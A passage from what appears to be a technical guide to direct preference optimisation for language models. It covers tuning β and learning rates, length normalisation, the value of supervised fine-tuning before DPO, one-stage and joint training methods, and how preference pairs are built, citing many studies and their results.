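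Kruzhilov explains the peak with a simple model where training on a pair effectively stops once the gradient with respect to the log-probability difference falls below some tolerance τ. This gradient starts at β/2, so no training happens if β is less than 2τ. The movement is greatest when β is about 4.6τ and shrinks after that. In his runs τ was about 0.0006, which puts the peak near 0.003, far below the 0.05 to 0.5 that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends. Within that range, a larger β still means less movement, as traditionally understood. Most developers also use optimisers such as AdamW, which rescale each update by the size of recent gradients and so hide much of the effect until β is very small.

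Developers can't choose β by looking for the lowest loss, because the loss depends only on the product of β and the change in the difference between the log-probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses. For example, a β of 0.1 with a change of 5 and a β of 0.05 with a change of 10 both give a margin of 0.5 and a loss of 0.474. Two of Kruzhilov's runs had nearly identical loss curves, but one had a KL divergence about three times that of the other, and their win rates on the chat test AlpacaEval 2 differed by about 14 percentage points. All these experiments used small models and LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters, so the exact numbers may not carry over to full training of large models.

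DPO usually needs a very small learning rate, which sets the size of each step. Rafailov and colleagues used 10⁻⁶, reached gradually over the first 150 steps, with β = 0.1 for most tasks and 0.5 for summarisation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls the rates that eventually worked "surprisingly low" and links the delay in DPO's adoption partly to the search for them. Xu and colleagues used 8 × 10⁻⁵ in SFT trials for Apertus 1.5, 80 times their rate for offline DPO. DPO probably needs a smaller rate partly because a log-probability can rise only to zero but can fall without limit, so large steps on rejected answers can quickly move the policy far from the reference model.

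The Apertus team ran 60 combinations of learning rate, β and batch size with the standard loss, starting from an SFT checkpoint of the earlier 8-billion-parameter model. Nine of the ten best runs used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ or 10⁻⁶, and none of the ten used a β of 0.5 or more. Batch size mattered little. The ten runs' average scores were within half a point of one another, so β and the learning rate have to be in the right range but needn't be exact. The team tried no learning rate above 10⁻⁶, so the results don't show whether a higher one would have done worse.

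Choosing β also assumes that the reference model is worth staying near. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) compared DPO on a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with losses that define the reward differently, and DPO did best. It also beat ORPO, which needs no reference model. The researchers looked at the probability of the token that ends an answer and concluded that keeping the policy close to the reference model helped stabilise its behaviour.

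### Length normalisation and the two values of β in Apertus 1.5

The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so small changes per token can add up to a large reward for a long answer. Suppose the chosen answer has 400 tokens and the rejected one 100, and training raises the log-probability of every token in both by 0.01. The summed log-ratios are then 4 and 1, and with β = 0.1 the margin is 0.3, even though the policy has learned nothing about which answer is better. If the chosen answer were the shorter one, the margin would be −0.3.

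Length normalisation divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in its answer. Both averages are then 0.01 and the margin is zero. *Limite 1B* (2026) uses this version for the same reason, with β = 5. So does the DPO recipe for the Allen Institute's OLMo 2.

Length normalisation also changes the multiplier on each token. The summed loss gives every token in a pair the same multiplier, while the normalised loss gives a token in a 100-token answer four times the multiplier of one in a 400-token answer. As a result, shared opening words cancel exactly only if the two answers have the same length. The derivation produces the sum rather than the mean, so the case for length normalisation is practical.

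The practical case for length normalisation is fairly good. Xu and colleagues tested both losses from the same SFT checkpoint. The best run with the standard loss raised the average benchmark score by 4.1 points, and the best with length normalisation raised it by 5.5. They tuned the standard loss more, so extra tuning doesn't explain the difference. But they made only one such comparison, on one 8-billion-parameter model.

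The best value of β was 0.05 for the standard loss and 25 for the normalised one. The second number looks like a constraint 500 times as strong, but the scales are different. A mean over 500 tokens is 500 times smaller than the sum, so β has to be 500 times larger to give the same margin. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) uses this as a conversion rule:

β for the normalised loss = β for the summed loss × typical answer length in tokens

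Its typical length is the median, across the training pairs, of each pair's average answer length. The two versions match exactly only when both answers have that length.

The final Apertus 1.5 recipe uses both scales. The 70-billion-parameter model first went through offline DPO, on a fixed set of pairs, with length normalisation, β = 25 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. It then went through online DPO, on pairs sampled from the current policy and judged during training, with β = 0.1 and no length normalisation listed. A β of 25 on the normalised scale equals 0.1 on the summed scale for answers of 250 tokens, and 0.025 for answers of 1,000 tokens. The two stages therefore held the model about equally tightly for answers of ordinary length, even though 25 is 250 times 0.1.

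| Setting in Apertus 1.5 | Offline DPO (70B) | Online DPO (70B) |
|---|---|---|
| β as published | 25, on the mean log-ratio | 0.1, on the summed log-ratio |
| Equivalent β on the sum, 250-token answers | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Equivalent β on the sum, 1,000-token answers | 0.025 | 0.1 |
| Learning rate | 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

A β value that works in one version of the loss would work badly in the other. With β = 25 in the summed loss, the second row of the worked example would have a margin of 125 and a gradient weight of practically zero, so the policy would stop learning from a pair after a tiny move in the right direction. Using a β suited to the summed loss in the normalised loss leaves the policy almost unconstrained. Xu and colleagues came close to testing this when they set β to 0.5 in the normalised loss, which equals 0.001 on the summed scale for 500-token answers. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁷,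 the chat score on AlpacaEval rose from 5.1 to 42.9, but the score on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, fell from 54.1 to 40.9. With β = 25 and a learning rate ten times as high, BBH fell by only half a point.

That sweep also shows why developers have to tune β and the learning rate together. Of the four β values in the original grid, only 25 improved on the SFT checkpoint at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶. Raising β to 50 and 100 cut the best gain to 4.4 and 3.2 points, which is consistent with the policy no longer being able to move far enough.

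### The original experiments

In Rafailov and colleagues' sentiment task, a model had to continue the opening words of a film review so that the review was positive. The team fine-tuned GPT-2 Large on reviews, sampled four continuations for each of 25,000 openings and formed all six possible pairs from each set. A sentiment classifier labelled the pairs and also served as the true reward. The team could therefore measure the reward that a method obtains at a given KL divergence from the reference model, which is what the theory is about.

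Across 22 training runs with various methods and settings, DPO obtained the highest reward at every level of KL divergence, beating even versions of PPO that received the classifier's score directly. Both methods pursue the same goal, so the result reflects how well each one optimised, and a better-tuned PPO might have narrowed the gap. It's good evidence that the algebra works in practice on a task with short texts and one clear criterion.

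For summarisation, the team started from a 6-billion-parameter GPT-J model already trained with SFT on Reddit posts and their summaries. The preference pairs came from human judgements of summaries by a similar model. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best sampling setting. PPO's quality dropped sharply when sampling became more random, while DPO's was more stable. In a direct comparison, human judges preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58% of the time. GPT-4 agreed with the human judges in 67% of these cases, about as often as the judges agreed with one another.

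As a control in the same experiment, the team fine-tuned the SFT model further on the chosen summaries alone, which did not improve it significantly. DPO started from the same model and used the same chosen summaries, so its gain must have come from the contrast with the rejected summaries, not from extra training on good examples.

The summarisation models were also tested on news articles, which they had not been trained on. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to the reference ones 36% of the time and PPO's 26% of the time. Both rates were much lower than on Reddit posts, where DPO also did better than PPO.

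The dialogue task used 170,000 conversations from Anthropic in which people had marked the better of two final replies. GPT-4 compared DPO's replies with the chosen replies in the data set, and DPO was the only computationally efficient method to improve on them. It roughly matched a method that generated 128 replies for every prompt and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The comparison with PPO was weak because the team couldn't find a prompt or sampling setting at which an existing PPO model beat the untuned base model, so they used the best-of-128 method as a stand-in.

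Dialogue also raised a practical problem, because no SFT checkpoint was available. Ideally, the SFT model writes the answers in the pairs and then serves as the reference. But the Anthropic replies came from an unknown language model, and Rafailov and colleagues started from Pythia, a base model with 2.8 billion parameters. For such cases, they recommend running SFT on the chosen answers first, then using the resulting checkpoint both as the reference and as the starting point for DPO. This makes the chosen answers reasonably probable under the reference model and reduces the mismatch with the unknown model that wrote them.

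## Why supervised fine-tuning comes first, and how much of it is needed

The result of DPO depends on what its reference model can already do, because the optimal policy is that model with each answer's probability multiplied by e^(r/β) and then rescaled. An answer that the reference model never gives therefore keeps a probability of zero, and one that it almost never gives gains little probability.

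### A good answer that the base model rarely gives

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers with rewards of 0, 1 and 3, and β is 1. The base model gives the best answer a probability of 0.01, and SFT raises it to 0.30.

| Answer | Reward | Multiplier e^r | Base model | Best policy from base model | SFT checkpoint | Best policy from SFT checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
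| B | 1 | 2.7 | 0.29 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| C | 3 | 20.1 | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.81 |

With the base model as the reference, the three products are 0.70, 0.79 and 0.20. They add up to 1.69, so answer C ends with a probability of 0.20/1.69, or 12%. With the SFT checkpoint as the reference, the products are 0.30, 1.09 and 6.03, and answer C ends with a probability of 81%. The rewards and β are the same in both cases, so the odds of C against B rise by the same factor, e², or about 7.4. They rise from 1:29 to about 1:4 with the base model, and from 3:4 to more than 5:1 with the SFT checkpoint.

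A smaller β would make up the difference here. With β = 0.4, the best policy from the base model also gives answer C a probability of 81%, but it moves much further from its reference model, with a KL divergence of 3.4 compared with 0.58 for the policy that starts from SFT. Even β = 0.4 would not be enough if the base model gave answer C a one-in-a-million chance, because it would raise that chance to only about 0.04%.

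SFT has no such handicap, because its loss contains no reference model and pushes hardest on the tokens that the model finds least likely.

The difference matters more for long answers. Raising the probability of each of 200 tokens from 0.5 to 0.8 raises the answer's log-probability by 94, which gives an implicit reward of 9.4 when β = 0.1. If the rejected answer's log-probability stayed the same, the gradient weight would fall to 0.05 after the first 30 of that 94, so DPO would almost stop learning from the pair long before the answer became likely.

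### Why finite data may miss the ideal

The figures of 12% and 81% describe the ideal policy, calculated as if the preference data covered every answer. Real pairs cover very few. Suppose all the pairs compare A with B, and none includes C. With the SFT checkpoint as the reference model, a policy that gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.041, 0.149 and 0.810 has the same DPO loss as one that gives them 0.214, 0.776 and 0.010, because B is 3.6 times as probable as A in both. Nothing in the data favours the policy with more of answer C. A good reference model makes the ideal result possible, but the preference pairs must also favour that result.

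Because the loss usually has no finite target, training can also raise the probability of a rare chosen answer well above its ideal value. The formal argument therefore gives a reason why a poor reference model is a handicap, but only experiments can measure how large the handicap is.

### Format, stopping and usable pairs

Another practical reason to start with SFT is that preference pairs are a poor way to teach a base model when to stop. Both answers in a pair normally end with the same closing marker. DPO raises the marker's probability after the chosen answer and lowers it after the rejected one, so the two updates largely cancel. The same happens with any format that both answers share. In SFT, every demonstration raises the probability of the format and the closing marker.

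SFT also makes it easier to collect pairs that resemble the model's own output. Li, Yu and Wang (2026), in *From SFT to RL*, trained a model to find security flaws in code. For DPO they sampled eight answers to each prompt from their SFT model, and a judge model marked each one as right or wrong. A prompt yields a pair only if the eight include at least one answer of each kind. Eight samples contain a correct answer for about 8% of prompts if the model answers correctly 1% of the time, and for about 94% if it answers correctly 30% of the time. Developers can take the chosen answers from a stronger model instead, but then the answers in each pair differ because they come from different models, as well as in quality.

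### Runs that skip supervised fine-tuning

Feng and Yang (2026), in *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, found that almost nothing was lost by running DPO without SFT. They trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, to decide whether two Quora questions mean the same thing. For DPO, they used the correct label as the chosen answer and the incorrect label as the rejected one.

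| Training | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| DPO alone | 89.46% |
| SFT alone | 89.87% |
| Three passes of SFT, then DPO | 89.77% |
| Nine passes of SFT, then DPO | 90.05% |

The highest and lowest scores differ by 0.59 points, or about 240 of the 40,430 question pairs in the development set. Feng and Yang ran each setup once and reported the score of its best checkpoint on that same set, so they don't treat the differences as statistically significant.

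The task also suits DPO unusually well. The model has only two possible answers, so lowering the wrong one always raises the right one. It gives a score s to each label through an added output layer, so it has no format to learn and no need to learn when to stop. With two labels, the probability of the correct one is σ(s_correct − s_wrong), and the SFT loss is

−log σ(s_correct − s_wrong)

The DPO loss that Feng and Yang print has no reference term. It takes the difference between the two log-probabilities, which with two labels is the same as the difference between the two scores, and multiplies it by β:

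−log σ(β(s_correct − s_wrong))

With β = 1, this would be exactly the SFT loss. Feng and Yang used β = 0.2. If their code follows the printed formula, "DPO alone" was SFT with a rescaled loss, and a near tie is expected. The near tie is very weak evidence about whether DPO alone could turn a base model into an assistant.

In *When Inverse Data Outperforms*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) found a clearer difference on harder problems. They took 1,000 reasoning problems with worked solutions and generated a reversed version of each, in which the model must work back from the answer to the original problem's conditions. In their DPO pairs, the chosen answer solves the problem in the prompt and the rejected answer solves its reversed counterpart. The scores below are averages over three tests of mathematics and science.

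| Training on the mixed problems | 7B model | 14B model |
|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | 34.5% | 44.1% |
| SFT alone | 31.5% | 53.6% |
| SFT, then DPO | 38.6% | 55.9% |

SFT followed by DPO did best at both sizes, but both models were instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5. They had already been through post-training, so "DPO alone" means only that they skipped an additional round of SFT. The amounts of training also differed greatly, with SFT making ten passes through the solutions and DPO running for at most 200 steps at a learning rate 600 times smaller. Since the rejected answers address a different problem, a model can learn to tell them from the chosen ones without getting any better at solving either problem. The 7B model did better with DPO alone than with SFT alone, probably because SFT on the mixture worked badly at that size. After SFT on only the reversed problems, it scored 46.6%,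 well above all three 7B scores in the table.

*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) provides a better test because it starts from real base models. It reports more than 1,000 fine-tuning experiments on Llama and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters, trained separately for summarisation, helpfulness, instruction following and grade-school mathematics. Applying DPO directly to the smaller base models brought little or no improvement on any task. Larger models improved at summarisation and instruction following once they had enough preference pairs, but improved only modestly at mathematics.

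The team then trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 10,000 examples, using none, 100 or 1,000 of them for SFT. Instruction following improved gradually with more SFT, while mathematics improved sharply. The researchers reported that a small SFT phase improved results on benchmarks such as GSM8K by 15 to 20%.

To find out why, they read the answers to 50 GSM8K problems. The base model often replied with a word or a short phrase, even when the system message included instructions to reason step by step in a set format. DPO on 10,000 pairs made it show its steps more often, but it still didn't follow the format reliably. Moving 1,000 of the examples to SFT fixed this problem.

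This is close to the worked example. A step-by-step solution is a good answer that the base model rarely gives, and DPO penalises the policy for moving towards it. Lowering β should therefore help, and mathematics scores did rise slightly when Raghavendra and colleagues ran DPO on the base model with values below 0.1. Raghavendra's blog post on the same research, *Disentangling Post training performance from data*, explains that after SFT the reward signal can improve the accuracy of the reasoning rather than its style. That fits the results, although the experiments don't separate the effect of the reference model from the effect of having seen some worked solutions.

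### Dividing a fixed data budget

If a little SFT helps so much, a team with a limited budget has to decide how much of it to devote to SFT. Raghavendra and colleagues tested budgets of 100 to 20,000 examples, using 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or none of each budget for SFT and the rest for preference pairs.

With fewer than 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. As the number of examples grew beyond that, it was better for a larger share of them to be preference pairs, and a ratio of one demonstration to three pairs was often among the best. The ratio could matter more than the total number of examples. On summarisation, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples with a quarter used for SFT did about as well as 20,000 with three quarters used for SFT.

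These comparisons assume that a demonstration and a preference pair cost the same, but they don't always. The team paid about $0.0023 for each demonstration written by GPT-4o and $0.0011 for each preference label. They estimate from other researchers' figures that people charge $0.50 to $1.00 for a demonstration and about $0.67 for a preference label. When they reran the comparison with various price ratios, spending more on pairs after some initial SFT was still the better choice, unless the budget was small or demonstrations were much cheaper than labels.

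The result applies to a team that trains a model for one skill at a time and already has the prompts. A general assistant needs many skills, and some of them may be missing from the preference data. On mathematics, even the best split was only modestly better than spending everything on SFT. GPT-4o judged the summaries and the helpfulness of the answers, so those two results reflect its biases.

In *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) studied general chat by fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model on between 1% and 100% of UltraChat, a collection of 207,865 synthetic conversations. They then applied DPO and seven related methods to each checkpoint. With 5 to 10% of the conversations (about 10,400 to 20,800), the models reached at least 95% of the score they reached with all of them.

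That is still far more than LIMA's 1,000 examples, but far fewer than Tülu 3's roughly 939,000 prompts. The score came from AlpacaEval 2, a chat test, so it can't show whether the other 90% of the data would have helped with code, tool use or less common languages.

### Small steps or many passes

The amount of SFT a model gets depends on the learning rate as well as the number of examples. In *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025) kept the data the same but lowered the learning rate from the usual 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁶ for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model and to 10⁻⁶ for Mistral 7B. Both models then went through DPO with unchanged settings and were scored by their win rates on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for the judge's preference for long answers.

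| Model | Stage | Usual SFT rate | Smaller SFT rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | After SFT | 5.8% | 6.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | After DPO | 17.3% | 19.4% |
| Mistral 7B | After SFT | 5.7% | 6.7% |
| Mistral 7B | After DPO | 15.6% | 21.5% |

Lowering the SFT learning rate made little difference to results after SFT but a larger difference after DPO. Wang and colleagues explain this with a derivation that treats SFT as a special case of learning an implicit reward, like DPO. The reference model appears in the resulting SFT objective only as log π_ref(y | x), which doesn't depend on the policy and so has zero gradient. Nothing in the update therefore keeps the policy near the base model, and a smaller learning rate is a crude way to limit how far it moves.

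The experiment is stronger evidence for using a smaller learning rate than for this explanation. The models trained at the usual rate were checkpoints released by another team, so the learning rate may not have been the only difference. With SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model, the smaller rate helped Llama, but Mistral's score on Arena-Hard, a test with difficult user prompts, fell from 22.6% to 14.9%.

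The team also tried two other SFT losses that keep a reference term in the gradient. With one of them, Mistral scored 6.2% after SFT, slightly worse than the 6.7% from ordinary SFT at the smaller rate, but 23.1% after DPO, compared with 21.5%. With the same loss, Llama scored 5.1% instead of 6.3% after SFT, but 20.1% instead of 19.4% after DPO. The checkpoint that scores best after SFT is therefore not always the best starting point for DPO, so a team with the resources should run DPO from several checkpoints and compare the final models.

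Wang and colleagues also stopped SFT early and ran DPO from the intermediate checkpoints. Most of the benefit had arrived by step 150, or 19,200 UltraChat conversations at 128 per step. This is very close to the 10% at which Gorbatovski and colleagues, using a different method, saw their chat scores level off.

In code security, Li and colleagues found that more SFT led to better results after DPO. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on reasoning traces from DeepSeek R1 and ran DPO from checkpoints saved after different numbers of passes. The model got credit only if it found the flaw in a piece of code and recognised that the corrected version no longer had it. With five passes of SFT instead of one, the score after DPO was 34.9% higher in relative terms. The same change raised the score of ORPO, a method that normally combines SFT and preference training, by 14.5%. ORPO did better than DPO after one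 pass and worse after five.

Part of DPO's larger gain may come from its data. Its pairs are made from the SFT model's own answers, so a stronger SFT model can also supply chosen answers of higher quality, and for more of the prompts. ORPO's answers came from the teacher model. Li and colleagues also found that too much SFT limited what later reinforcement learning could achieve, because the model explored fewer alternatives.

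### Whether the findings agree

The teams varied different things and trained for different tasks, so their results are hard to compare, even though the chat experiments seem to point to less SFT and the security experiment to more.

| Study | What varied in SFT | Task | What worked best before preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raghavendra and colleagues | Share of a fixed budget | Four separate skills | Some SFT, often about a quarter of a large budget |
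| Gorbatovski and colleagues | Number of conversations | Chat | 5 to 10% of UltraChat gave most of the benefit |
| Wang and colleagues | Learning rate | Chat | Smaller steps on the same data |
| Li and colleagues | Number of passes | Finding security flaws | Five passes rather than one |

The results are compatible if SFT has to continue until the model's own samples include good answers reasonably often. A base model can probably write a decent chat reply, so a few thousand conversations may be enough to make such replies common. In that case, smaller steps preserve more of what the model learned in pretraining. A 4-billion-parameter model is much less likely to analyse a subtle security flaw correctly, and further passes over the training data keep raising its chances. Grade-school mathematics seems to lie in between, since 1,000 examples were enough to bring out step-by-step solutions.

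No team has tested this explanation by varying the task and the amount of SFT together. The security model may instead have benefited from more passes because its data set was narrow, or because its learning rate was only half the usual one. Still, the explanation suggests a quick check before starting DPO. A developer can sample several answers to each training prompt and count how often at least one of them is good. More SFT will probably help if good answers are rare, but if they are common, collecting preference pairs is likely to be a better use of effort.

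### Combining both losses in one stage

ORPO, short for odds ratio preference optimisation, removes the separate SFT phase. It trains the base model on preference pairs with a loss that has an SFT term and a preference term:

L = −log p(chosen) − λ log σ(log[odds(chosen) / odds(rejected)])

Here p is the geometric mean of an answer's token probabilities, p/(1 − p) is the answer's odds, and λ is the weight of the preference term. If p is 0.6 for the chosen answer and 0.4 for the rejected one, the odds are 1.5 and 0.67. The SFT term is then 0.51, and the preference term, with λ = 1, is 0.37. The loss has no reference model, so the objection about multiplying tiny reference probabilities doesn't apply. The SFT term teaches the model the format, while the preference term raises the odds of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one.

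Gorbatovski and colleagues noticed that the preference term already raises the chosen answer's probability, which might make the SFT term redundant. They therefore compared the original ORPO with a version that runs SFT first and then uses the preference term alone. Both used the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the UltraFeedback data set, with similar amounts of training.

| Starting point | Loss | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
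|---|---|---|
| Base model | ORPO, both terms | 14.8% |
| SFT checkpoint | ORPO, both terms | 13.4% |
| SFT checkpoint | ORPO, preference term only | 24.1% |
| SFT checkpoint | DPO | 23.4% |

Separating the phases raised ORPO's score from 14.8% to 24.1%, about level with DPO. The run in the second row also started from an SFT checkpoint but did no better than the one-stage run, so the lack of a good starting point doesn't fully explain the weakness. Keeping the SFT term in the loss seems to be the problem, perhaps because it trains the model to copy the chosen answers while the other term trains it to separate them from the rejected ones.

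A second one-stage method, ASFT, gained less from the same change, rising from 14.5% to 16.4%. The researchers tuned the learning rate and λ for each setup, so poor settings probably don't explain the gap. But the results come from one model size, tested on chat with a GPT-4 judge. A team that has only preference pairs and wants the simplest pipeline may still accept a lower score to run only one stage.

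### Joint training against forgetting

When the two phases run in sequence, the model may lose some of what it learned in the first, because the second optimises a different loss on different data. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning* (Fernando, Shen and colleagues, 2024) proposes training on both objectives at once. One way to do this is to add the two losses together, but computing both at every step takes more time and memory.

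The first method, ALRIGHT, trains on one randomly chosen loss at each step. With a setting of 0.25, about a quarter of the updates are DPO and the rest are SFT. The second method, MAXRIGHT, estimates how far each loss is from the best value it could reach on its own, weights the two gaps, and trains on the loss with the larger weighted gap. To save computation, it can compare the losses only occasionally and use older values in between.

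Fernando and colleagues prove that, for a simplified model, sequential training on some data sets stays a fixed distance from the best compromise between the two losses, however long each phase lasts. With ALRIGHT, the distance shrinks towards zero, roughly in proportion to log T/√T after T steps.

The theorem is narrower than the paper's general criticism of sequential training, since it covers DPO followed by SFT, the opposite of the usual order. It also shows only that such data sets exist, not that they are common. When SFT comes first, the DPO loss keeps the policy somewhat close to the SFT checkpoint. Fernando and colleagues argue that this cannot prevent forgetting, because the two phases use different data, but they don't prove it for SFT followed by DPO.

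They also fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on machine-written instructions and human preference data. MMLU is a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. The win rate comes from GPT-4 Turbo's comparisons of the model's answers with those in the preference data. Each range covers three ways of balancing the two losses.

| Method | Win rate | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| One phase after the other | 57.2–65.6% | 72.7–73.2% |
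| Both losses added together | 81.9–88.4% | 72.3–73.5% |
| ALRIGHT | 85.8–88.3% | 72.7–75.5% |
| MAXRIGHT | 83.8–86.6% | 72.4–74.2% |

The win rates improved by at least 18 points at every balance, while MMLU barely changed and sometimes fell. Adding the losses increased running time by up to 58%, whereas ALRIGHT and MAXRIGHT took little longer than sequential training. The sequential algorithm runs DPO first, so its low win rates may largely reflect SFT overwriting the preferences the model had just learned. That would be good evidence against finishing with SFT on unrelated data, but much weaker evidence against SFT followed by DPO.

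These results also seem to conflict with those for ORPO, where combining SFT with preference training did harm, but the setups differ. ORPO applies both losses to the same pairs, while Fernando and colleagues used separate data for each, so the SFT updates could preserve abilities that the pairs didn't cover. Joint training isn't always easy, and Wang and colleagues describe several failed attempts to combine SFT and DPO.

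*Llama 3* and similar recipes partly avoid the choice by repeating the two phases over several rounds. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) discusses two other options: averaging the parameters of checkpoints from before and after preference training, and unified fine-tuning, which combines demonstrations and preferences in a single reward-based objective. The researchers expected merging two models to reduce forgetting, but it didn't in their experiments.

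### Preference training before supervised fine-tuning

Sometimes DPO has to come first because it produces the model that writes the SFT data. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) used this order to give models a consistent character. The study covered three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families and 11 personas, including a sarcastic assistant, a loving one and a deliberately malicious one.

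For each persona, the team wrote about ten first-person statements, such as one expressing a willingness to tease the user gently. A stronger model, GLM 4.5 Air, used these statements to answer prompts in character. For DPO, its answers were the chosen ones and the smaller model's ordinary answers were the rejected ones. This phase wasn't purely DPO, because the loss also included a small SFT term on the chosen answers.

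The resulting model then generated its own SFT data, consisting of 10,000 reflections on its character, such as an encyclopedia-style biography, and 2,000 ten-turn conversations with itself. Maiya and colleagues fine-tuned it on these 12,000 transcripts for one pass to teach it details of the character that the original statements didn't contain.

To test how well the model kept its persona after training, the team started each conversation with an answer from the original model and had the trained model continue. A classifier then tried to identify the persona from the continuation. The table below gives the classifier's F1 scores, where 1 means perfect identification. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which a judge model rated the answers after both phases more coherent than those after DPO alone.

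| Model | F1 after DPO | F1 after DPO and SFT | Judged more coherent after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.79 | 0.95 | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.66 | 0.86 | 75.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.84 | 0.95 | 87.9% |

The second phase clearly strengthened the character. SFT may have overwritten the result of DPO in Fernando and colleagues' experiments, but it didn't here, probably because the DPO model had written the new data itself and showed its character in every transcript. The coherence scores are weaker evidence because the judge, GLM 4.5 Air, had also supplied the chosen answers.

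An initial SFT phase is still needed. All three models were instruction-tuned releases, so they could already hold a conversation, follow a system message and stop at the end of an answer. The full sequence was ordinary post-training, then DPO, then a second kind of SFT. Maiya and colleagues didn't compare this with the reverse order, and couldn't have done so with the same data, because the DPO-trained model wrote the transcripts used in the later SFT.

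## Which preference pairs teach the fine-tuned model something

A good SFT checkpoint makes better answers attainable, but which way DPO moves the model depends on the preference pairs. The chosen answer in a pair may be excellent or just less bad than the rejected one. Two teams started from the same SFT checkpoint, Tülu 3's 8-billion-parameter model, and reached seemingly opposite conclusions about how much the quality of the chosen answer matters.

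### From prompts to pairs

To build a preference pair, a developer takes a prompt, collects several answers to it, scores them and picks two. For the fixed set of pairs behind Apertus 1.5, Xu and colleagues reused the prompts from Olmo 3's preference data, which cover reasoning, code, mathematics, safety, instruction following and multilingual chat. They discarded the original answers and labels. After removing overlaps with their tests and anything longer than 3,600 tokens, they had 245,898 pairs.

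The new answers came from a pool of 24 models with 0.5 billion to 675 billion parameters, so their quality varied widely. An LLM judge, Qwen3-235B, rated each answer from one to five for truthfulness, helpfulness, honesty and instruction following. For each quality, the team averaged the five possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each, instead of taking the most likely rating. If the judge gives probabilities of 0.1 to a 3, 0.6 to a 4 and 0.3 to a 5, the score is 4.2. The average separates answers that would otherwise tie at 4. The final score was the mean over the four qualities. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring answer the rejected one.

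Zephyr's developers, by contrast, had picked the rejected answer at random. Xu and colleagues chose the best-and-worst rule because Melikidze and colleagues (2026) had compared several rules and found that it worked best.

### On-policy and off-policy pairs

These Apertus pairs are off-policy because other models wrote the answers. Developers make on-policy pairs by sampling answers from the model being trained or, in a looser sense of the term, from the SFT checkpoint just before DPO starts.

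DPO's loss depends on ratios of probabilities, so a pair can reduce the loss without noticeably changing the model's answers. If the SFT model gives a bad answer 30% of the time, halving that probability frees 15 percentage points for other answers. If it gives the bad answer once in a million times, halving the probability reduces the loss by the same amount but has no visible effect. With β = 0.1, lowering a rejected answer's log-probability from −300 to −320 produces a margin of 2 and cuts the loss from 0.693 to 0.127, although the model would never have given that answer. Such a pair helps mainly through its effect on similar answers that the model does give.

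Off-policy answers can also carry traces of the models that wrote them. In *Research in the Wild*, their slides about applying academic work to Olmo 3, Geng and Lambert (2026) list data problems that include models identifying themselves as ChatGPT, DeepSeek or Qwen. As in Wang and colleagues' experiments, they also saw the weaker of two SFT checkpoints end up ahead after DPO, here by a wide margin.

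In *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested adding a small amount of on-policy data to preference pairs for 41,633 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public data set. For a tenth of the prompts, they sampled eight answers from the SFT checkpoint and paired the best one with the existing chosen answer. The answer in each pair that a reward model scored higher became the new chosen answer.

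The length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 34.5% to 39.4%, and accuracy on GSM8K rose from 80.8% to 82.2%. The score on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, fell from 58.6 to 56.7. Raising the on-policy share to a fifth produced no further gain. When the chosen answers were poorer to begin with, the same change raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate by only about two points. Since the procedure sometimes replaces a chosen answer with a better one, the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of training on the model's own answers.

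In trials for Apertus 1.5, pairs freshly sampled from the policy raised the smaller model's IFEval score from 80.2 to 86.1, while the fixed off-policy pairs left it at 80.0. But off-policy pairs can teach a model a great deal, and most of the evidence for delta learning comes from them.

### The delta learning hypothesis

Many recipes take their chosen answers from models much stronger than the one being trained. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) asked whether this is necessary. They propose that DPO on some natural preference pairs improves the model beyond the quality of the chosen answers, even though those answers are no better than what the model can already produce. SFT on the same answers wouldn't help and might do harm. The improvement from DPO would have to come from the gap, or delta, between the two answers in each pair.

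In this form, the hypothesis is only that such pairs exist. Geng and Lambert make a stronger claim in their slides, that the relative gap in quality between the two answers matters more than the absolute quality of the better one.

In the main example, Llama 3.2 3B wrote the chosen answers to general prompts from Tülu 3, and Llama 3.2 1B wrote the rejected ones. The team didn't score the answers but assumed that the larger model's answer was better. On GSM8K, the 3B model scores 75.7% and the 1B model scores 44.4%. Geng and Lambert's slides give the figures for SFT.

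| Further training of the Tülu 3 SFT checkpoint | GSM8K |
|---|---|
| None | 76.0% |
| SFT on the 3B model's answers | 70.3% |
| SFT on the 1B model's answers | 46.4% |
| DPO, 3B answers over 1B answers | 81.5% |

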